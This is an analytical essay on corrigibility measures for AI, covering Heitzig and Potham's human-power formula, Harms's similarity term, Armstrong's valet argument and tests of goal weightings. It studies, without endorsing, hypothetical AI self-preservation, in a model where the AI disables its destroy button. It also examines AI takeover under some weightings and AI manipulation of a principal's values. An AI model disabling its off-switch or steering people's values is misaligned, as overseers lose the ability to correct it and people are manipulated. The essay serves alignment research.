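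Applying the same formula to goals as to people would not help, because any goal with no chance of being achieved would make the sum infinite. Each of the original three courses in the four-outcome example leaves some goal with no chance, so all three would get the worst possible score, as they do under the worst-case rule. Another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms rules this out by requiring that adding an unattainable goal leave a person's power unchanged.

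The 2026 paper restates the combination in bits and extends it over time:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power)

L = −log₂ E[(the sum over present and future steps u of γ^u × 2^(−ηP))^ρ].

P is everyone's power at one moment, and L is long-term power. The parameters η and ρ, both above 0, make the AI avoid both periods of very low power and uncertain outcomes. The AI favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always take the one with the highest L, because the measure may have missed something important.

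### What an AI that maximises human power would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one small grid. A locked door separated a human from the green square they wanted to reach. The AI treated every open cell as a possible goal and did not know about the green square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that an AI can be useful without guessing a person's goal, at least when one obstacle blocks many goals. Opening a locked door adds options and removes almost none, so the test does not cover cases like the wood, where the AI creates some options by destroying another.

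The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but Heitzig and Potham work out what their AI would do in several simple models. In one, the AI chooses how many options to offer a person who is more likely to pick the wrong one from a longer menu. It offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the AI offers six options, and the person gets the one they want about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent if it offered three. The AI prefers the longer menu because it counts all six goals, although the person has only one.

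In another model, a person gives the wrong order 1 time in 10. The AI does best by asking for confirmation once before it acts. With a discount rate of 0.99, this raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would give a slightly lower chance than asking once, because of the delay and the risk that the person fails to confirm a correct order.

The most important result for corrigibility concerns two buttons, one that pauses the AI and one that destroys it. The AI can enable or disable either button, and in most cases it keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A working button adds one bit to the person's power, because it doubles the number of goals they can attain, but destroying the AI would permanently end its help. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI then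 disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it, and leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to use it in fewer than about one in eleven steps.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the AI refuses to be destroyed only when refusing increases human power as they measure it. By the narrow definition of corrigibility, however, an AI that disables its off-switch has failed. Giving all goals equal weight contributes to this failure, because a person's wish to destroy the AI is then only one goal among very many, and the AI counts what its help would be worth for all the others.

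The AI in this model has no explicit distribution over the person's actual goals, but it uses the probabilities that the person will press each button. Those probabilities depend on what the person wants, so the AI's predictions can bring back similar information about goals.

### Counting a list of goals

Because the power formula sums over goals, it gives equal weight to every goal on the designer's list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that the list can distort the result, by mistake or through manipulation. Some goals come in many more variations than others, and some are much broader.

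Their suggested remedy is to drop the separate list and make every state in the AI's model of the world a goal. In a world that branches and never returns to an earlier state, a person's power then follows a simple rule:

2^power(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum over next states s′ of (chance of reaching s′ when aiming for it)^ζ × 2^power(s′).

The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. The rule is easier to compute, and nobody can manipulate it by adding variations of a favourite goal to the list. But the weights now depend on how the model divides the world into states. If we ignore discounting, a person in a cell who can count bricks in ninety-nine ways, each leading to its own final state, has log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, while someone with two substantial alternatives has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

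The 2026 paper also suggests a compromise in which the AI starts out ignorant of people's goals and replaces the sum with a weighted average, whose weights it updates. By adjusting how fast the AI learns and forgets, a designer could set it anywhere between a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant. But the designer would again face the whole question of how to choose and update the weights.

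### Diverse auxiliary goals

Another way to depend less on the distribution is to use it only in a lower-priority objective. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, the auxiliary goals need only be diverse, and they belong to an objective that ranks below waiting for the human.

A badly chosen list of auxiliary goals therefore cannot make the AI stop waiting for the human. Non-obstruction and the power measures lack this safeguard because their results depend entirely on which goals are chosen.

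A diverse set of auxiliary goals can still leave a particular loss unpenalized. Suppose the AI could bring about any of the four outcomes itself, and its auxiliary goals are the car park, the school, the clinic and having any building at all. The AI can achieve each of these goals just as well after it fells the wood, so the penalty for felling it is zero. Adding goal A makes the penalty positive, but if the penalty averages over thirty goals and only one of them needs the wood, the loss is divided by thirty.

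## What each choice assumes about human values

It would be convenient if scoring many possible goals meant that a designer could stay ignorant of human values altogether. No choice of distribution or combining rule achieves that, but several remove the need for the piece of knowledge that is hardest to get. A measure may depend on any of four things:

- what the principal actually wants
- which goals a person might plausibly have
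- which differences between outcomes matter to people
- which ways of influencing a person count as manipulation

A person can know some of these without knowing the others. An estate agent who has just met a client doesn't know what sort of house the client wants. But the agent knows that some people want a garden and hardly anyone wants a flooded cellar, that the number of bedrooms matters and the boiler's serial number doesn't, and that hiding the surveyor's report would trick the client.

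| Choice | Actual goal | Plausible goals | Differences that matter | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | not needed | the list of goals | how finely the list divides outcomes | through the model of how the principal acts |
| Simplicity weights | not needed | left to the language | left to the language | through the same model |
| Harms's full measure | rough estimate | left to the language | left to the language | a separate similarity term |
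| Learned weights | estimated | the starting list | the features on that list | needed to tell evidence from the AI's own influence |
| Non-obstruction | not needed | the set S | S and the margin | through the model of how the principal acts |
| Empowerment | not needed | not needed | the states the AI's model tells apart | ignored |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | not needed | a list that covers every state | the states the AI's model tells apart | through the model of how people act |

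Empowerment comes closest to requiring no assumptions about human values, but the last column shows its drawback. Suppose the AI chooses OPEN and then talks every town into building the school, whatever the town wanted. Empowerment stays at 1.58 bits, because the formula doesn't depend on what the town is likely to do. The average under equal weights falls from 0.75 to 0.25, since only the towns that wanted a school now get what they want.

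### The case for leaving out the principal's goal

The best argument for ignoring the principal's actual goal is that the principal knows it, or at least knows it better than the AI does. The goal is private, and the principal's actions are far more likely than the AI's guess to reflect it correctly. An AI that keeps the principal in control can therefore rely on those actions to show what the goal is.

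In the four-outcome example, give the AI the power to bring about any of the outcomes, and let it wait for the town's order. The town orders what it wants 9 times in 10. Each goal then scores 0.9, compared with 0.8 or 0 when the AI does nothing, so this AI passes non-obstruction with all four goals in S. Its average is 0.9 under any weights at all. The designer has no need to guess how likely the town is to want the wood, because the order carries that information. (An AI built to maximise the average would still override the order once a single goal had more than 0.9 of the weight. The argument favours building an AI that waits for orders, and does little for averaging.)

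Heitzig and Potham defend the same idea for their measure, arguing that human goals change, that observers cannot identify them and that any prediction of them is uncertain. Their AI instead relies on the structure of its world model, meaning which states exist, which actions are available and what leads to what. They object that two alternatives, starting from people's values or from a list of fundamental freedoms, would both require the AI to understand much more about what things mean to people. Their working hypothesis, still to be explored, is that an AI with no beliefs about anyone's actual goals can be useful as well as safe.

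The argument assumes that people act sensibly on their goals more often than they act against them, which seems safe for most purposes. It also assumes that they have goals to act on. This second assumption is less safe, and it matters a good deal for manipulation.

### Where the other kinds of knowledge come in

An AI that waits for orders still has to prepare for them. Suppose it can prepare for only two of the four outcomes before the town decides, so it scores 0.9 on those two goals and 0 on the others. It has to choose the two based on some view about which goals are plausible, and if the town wants something unusual, the AI will be unable to carry out its order.

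Orders also leave most things unsaid. "Keep the wood" doesn't mention the footpath, the dead trees or the rooks' nests. If the AI treats all these as irrelevant, it may fence off the path that was the reason for keeping the wood. If it treats every twig as important, it can't prune a branch without permission. It can ask, but to choose questions that are worth the town's time, it needs to know which differences people care about.

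Manipulation is harder, because an order is evidence of what the principal wants only if the AI didn't cause the principal to want it. An AI can change what a person does in pursuit of a given goal, for example by getting a shopper to buy blue shoes whatever his taste, or it can change the goal itself. Measures that model the principal's conduct register the first kind of influence, because it lowers the scores on most goals. But if an AI spent a year teaching a town to dislike trees, no goal's score would fall, because the town would only be less likely to want wood, and a town that did want it could still get it as easily as before.

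### Armstrong's valet

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argued that a strong form of corrigibility cannot avoid the problem of working out human values. He imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. The valet would do better to bring a representative selection, or to ask first what the billionaire wants to base his decision on.

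So far, no deep knowledge of values seems necessary. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him and, if the valet doesn't, whether he should still consider the billionaire's liking for flattery when choosing photographs. Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a badly distorted idea of what he was like then. The valet has to choose whether to serve the man as he is, as he was or as he imagines he was.

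In the last version, the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could draw his attention to administrative costs, health, animals, or people near home. Any of these would fit the billionaire's present values, but each would leave him with different values.

Forbidding particular methods, such as threats, lies and emotional abuse, doesn't avoid the problem if the AI can persuade anybody of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid these methods, but an AI that persuasive could reach the same result without them. He concludes that one has to judge by results, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with what they ideally should have ended up with. To do that, the AI must have done nearly all the work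 of establishing the person's values. It might get by with a range of acceptable results, or with knowing how the person's values depend on some fact it has yet to learn, but Armstrong thinks these would reduce the work only slightly.

He adds that once an AI knew the true values, corrigibility would contribute little, and the AI could simply maximise them. This is less convincing than the rest, because an AI is unlikely to be certain that it has got a person's values right, and the ability to correct it matters most when it has got them wrong.

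Proponents of non-obstruction credit Armstrong with observing that the strongest form of non-manipulation requires knowledge of human values. They explain that to avoid lowering the principal's score on any goal, the AI must know which kinds of conversation help someone with that goal and which exploit them. They also admit that it is unrealistic to treat a person as having a definite payoff function, and that the condition may not make sense without that assumption. For example, a policy function takes a goal and returns conduct, but the billionaire in the charity case has no settled goal to put into it.

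In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, Paul Christiano, whose account of corrigibility the essay criticised, proposed a test that doesn't need a theory of values. The person asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants to make them believe something, they tell it to stop, and it does. He argued that to get round the test, the AI would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more obvious failure. Armstrong replied that it is easy to mislead someone with truthful answers. The valet could truthfully say that he was doing his best to help his employer write his will.

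Wei Dai, another participant, described a case in which the AI has no bad intentions. An honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy offers to explain the arguments on a question, and explains them so clearly that the person adopts a mistaken view. Questioning the AI would reveal nothing, because it has nothing to hide. If it then defers to the person's current self, nothing will return them to their earlier view. Christiano agreed that the AI should defer to the person's current self and should influence their values only in the ways they want. He did not expect any AI to rule out moral error, and thought that changes such as compulsory schooling and weaker family ties may have shifted people's values without their endorsement more than AI will.

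Rohin Shah suggested that the AI's motives matter more than the outcome. Steering the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is fine if the AI has noticed that he is frugal, but wrong if it does so because such charities are easier to evaluate.

Under Christiano's and Shah's answers, the AI needs to know only how the person wants to be influenced, not where the person's values ought to end up. But many people have never considered how they want to be influenced, and Dai worried that the AI's own habits would then determine the answer. A list of forbidden tricks can be mostly enough for an assistant that is no more persuasive than a good salesman. The AI needs to know more as it becomes more persuasive and as its influence lasts longer, which is roughly what Armstrong claimed.

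### Harms's similarity term

Harms built a penalty for changing the principal's values directly into his measure:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Empowerment is his own measure of how much power the principal gains compared with when the AI does nothing. P(V | π) is the probability of each goal the principal might have if the AI follows policy π, and P(V | π₀) is the same if the AI does nothing. The function sim is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. One version he suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is the sum, over all goals, of the goal's probability under π times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀.

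He needed the similarity term because his measure of power doesn't penalize brainwashing. With the fixed weights Q, the AI has no reason to change the principal's values as an end in itself, but it would replace them if that happened to make the principal more powerful. He multiplied power by similarity because he saw no way to decide how many units of empowerment a given change in values is worth. The similarity term is meant to protect the values people really have, so it has to use an estimate of the principal's actual goals instead of Q.

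Suppose that, without the AI, the town wants the wood with probability 0.7 and each of the other three outcomes with probability 0.1. The AI publishes an accurate account of the shortage of school places. Some people change their minds, and the probabilities become 0.4 for the wood and 0.4 for the school. Then D is about 0.33 and the similarity is 0.72. The AI would publish the account only if doing so raised its empowerment score by at least 39 per cent. If the AI had produced the same shift by lying about the school, the similarity would also be 0.72, because it depends only on the probabilities with and without the AI.

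Now suppose a lobbyist is about to cause that shift by deceit, and the AI can expose him. The term compares the town's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing, and in that case the town would be fooled. Exposing the lobbyist keeps the town's values as they were but earns a similarity of 0.78, while standing by earns 1. Harms acknowledged both problems when he discussed the term, and described a stranger one. If an AI did nothing, its owners would probably replace it with another AI. If the replacement would have changed their values over the years, the term rewards the real AI for making the same changes.

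One reader of the essay said they had long been sceptical of proposals that promised corrigibility without an understanding of human values, because they didn't see how anyone could then stop their own AI, or somebody else's, from manipulating those values. The reader took the weakness of the similarity term as a sign that this worry was valid and that researchers had made essentially no progress on it. Harms conceded that an AI following his formalism would have to learn roughly what people value, or it could not tell when it was disturbing their values. But he still thought that corrigibility did not require people to understand human values beforehand.

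That distinction is real. The designer doesn't have to write the values down, and the AI's estimate of them can be fairly crude, because errors common to the cases with and without the AI partly cancel. But the estimate is still limited by how well preferences can be inferred from behaviour, and detecting a change is easier than telling whether it is welcome. The reader therefore replied that Harms's notion of corrigibility depends heavily on a notion of non-manipulation that nobody has yet formalised.

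In the discussion, Harms proposed a possible repair, which was to compare the AI's conduct with what would happen if it froze only for the present moment. The town's values would hardly change in a minute, so the AI could help guard against lobbyists, if the town asked, without much loss of similarity. Another reader suggested that each instruction should permit an ordinary amount of influence, so that "teach me about philosophy" would allow as much as a normal lesson does. Harms found this promising but worried that an AI might use its allowance badly, for example by trading it to a propagandist for resources.

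Harms prefers to train on examples, starting with conservative, uncontroversial ones from familiar tasks, and to train the AI to be passive everywhere else until people have reason to relax the limits. The reader who had raised the objection feared that the examples would mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation, and Harms agreed that they would begin as a hodgepodge. Under this approach, people's judgements about manipulation would enter through the choice of examples instead of through a formula.

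### Testing a proposed distribution

Assumptions about values enter through the goals, weights, language and scale, so a designer can vary each of these and watch what the AI does. A switch between OPEN and LEAVE ALONE is concerning because it means that a detail of the designer's setup determines whether the AI does something irreversible. A switch to DECIDE is also concerning, since the measure then no longer measures corrigibility. Each test is worth running with several estimates of the principal's competence, because the thresholds below assume that the town succeeds 8 times in 10.

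A designer can check the weights by splitting each outcome into variants that the principal would regard as much the same. In the example, under equal weights, the AI fells the wood when the list contains one or two variants of the wood and spares it when there are three. If a colleague could reasonably have written a list that reverses the decision, the designer should not rely on the weights to make that decision.

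A designer who uses simplicity weights can test them by recomputing them in every description language the designer would be willing to defend. If the AI takes over under any of these languages, that is enough reason to reject the weights. In the example, changing the language decided whether the AI felled the wood, and three extra bits on goals B, C and D were enough to cause a takeover.

One way to test a choice of weights is to raise the weight on each goal in turn, taking the difference equally from the others, and find the weight at which the AI takes over. Here that happens at 4/7, or about 0.57, on goal A. A choice passes if it can never give the goal that much weight. Equal weights pass easily, since they give each goal only 0.25. Learned weights fail after a single request. The mixture with a 0.4 share of learned weights only just passes, because it cannot give a goal more than 0.55.

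One test is to multiply one goal's payoffs by a factor and see how large it must be to change the AI's decision. Under equal weights, the AI stops felling the wood when goal A's payoff is multiplied by 2.75, and takes over when the factor exceeds 4. Nothing about this factor can be inferred from the principal's choices, so a takeover at 4 is a serious warning, and one at 1,000 is much less serious. Rescaling cannot affect a measure built on probabilities of success. For non-obstruction with a percentage margin, the test needs to shift the zero point instead.

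**Adding a goal the designer left out** can show whether a result depends on the choice of goals. The best people to ask for such goals are those who would object to an irreversible action the AI is about to take. Under non-obstruction, OPEN passes until someone adds A to S, and DECIDE passes until someone adds B. If adding one plausible goal would forbid an action, a person should review the action before the AI takes it. With an average, the warning sign is a change in which action scores highest. For example, LEAVE ALONE scores highest on a list of A and B but scores below OPEN once C and D are added.

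When a distribution fails a test, giving the AI a better course of action may help more than changing the weights. The next table repeats the tests but adds ASK, the course in which the AI announces its plan to fell the wood and the town can stop it.

| Test | Without ASK | With ASK |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of the wood | fells it at 1 or 2, spares it from 3 | asks, however many there are |
| Extra bits for B, C and D | takes over from 3 | takes over from 4 |
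| Weight on goal A | takes over above 0.57 | takes over above 0.83 |
| Payoff of goal A, multiplied | takes over above 4 | takes over above 15 |

ASK scores at least as well as LEAVE ALONE and OPEN on every goal, so no choice of weights can make the AI fell the wood without giving the town a chance to object. Takeover is still possible but needs more extreme weights than before. These figures assume that a town that wants the wood always objects in time. If it objects in time only 9 times in 10, the AI takes over when the weight on goal A passes 0.78.
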